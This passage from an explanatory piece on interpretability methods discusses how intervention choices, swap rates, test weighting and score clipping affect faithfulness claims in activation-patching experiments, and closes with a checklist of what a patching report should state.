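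The choice of interventions can matter far more than the margin. Asiaee tested another shrunken version of the digit-recognition network by swapping activations between images. The shrunken network agreed with the original 99.0% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 68.9% of the time when the chance was 50%. A claim that the shrunken network is faithful therefore means little unless it gives the swapping rate.

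Researchers often want to concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail. If they give those tests less weight, they can do this without changing the claim. For example, if one type of intervention makes up 10% of $\Pi$ but 40% of the tests, each of its results should count a quarter as much. But in Asiaee's trials, this approach usually took more tests than plain random sampling, even when the aim was to show that an explanation was poor.

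The bound applies only to the stated population, so results from one template or network support claims only about that template or network. Asiaee also scores any patch that worsens the behaviour as 0, which can inflate the average. If a patch fully restored the behaviour on half of the prompts and pushed it equally far the wrong way on the rest, the average would be 0 without this clipping but 0.5 with it.

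### What a patching report should state

Asiaee and *The Dead Salmons* both recommend that researchers report more than a single number. For a patching experiment, a reader needs to know:

- which model the researcher patched, and whether the claim is about that model or about models of its kind
- how the researcher chose the prompts, and how many templates they came from
- which activations the researcher replaced, at which word, with values from what source prompt, and what stayed fixed
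- the score, in raw points as well as percentages, and whether the researcher clipped it
- the average effect with its margin of error, and how much the effect varied between prompts, including how often it went the other way
- how many components, prompt pairs and scores the researcher tried, and whether the reported effect comes from fresh prompts
- what happened with matched random components, with components important for a different task, and in a network with random weights
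- which other explanations fit the results equally well
- whether the result held for other wordings and, if the claim goes beyond one model, for retrained networks and other sizes
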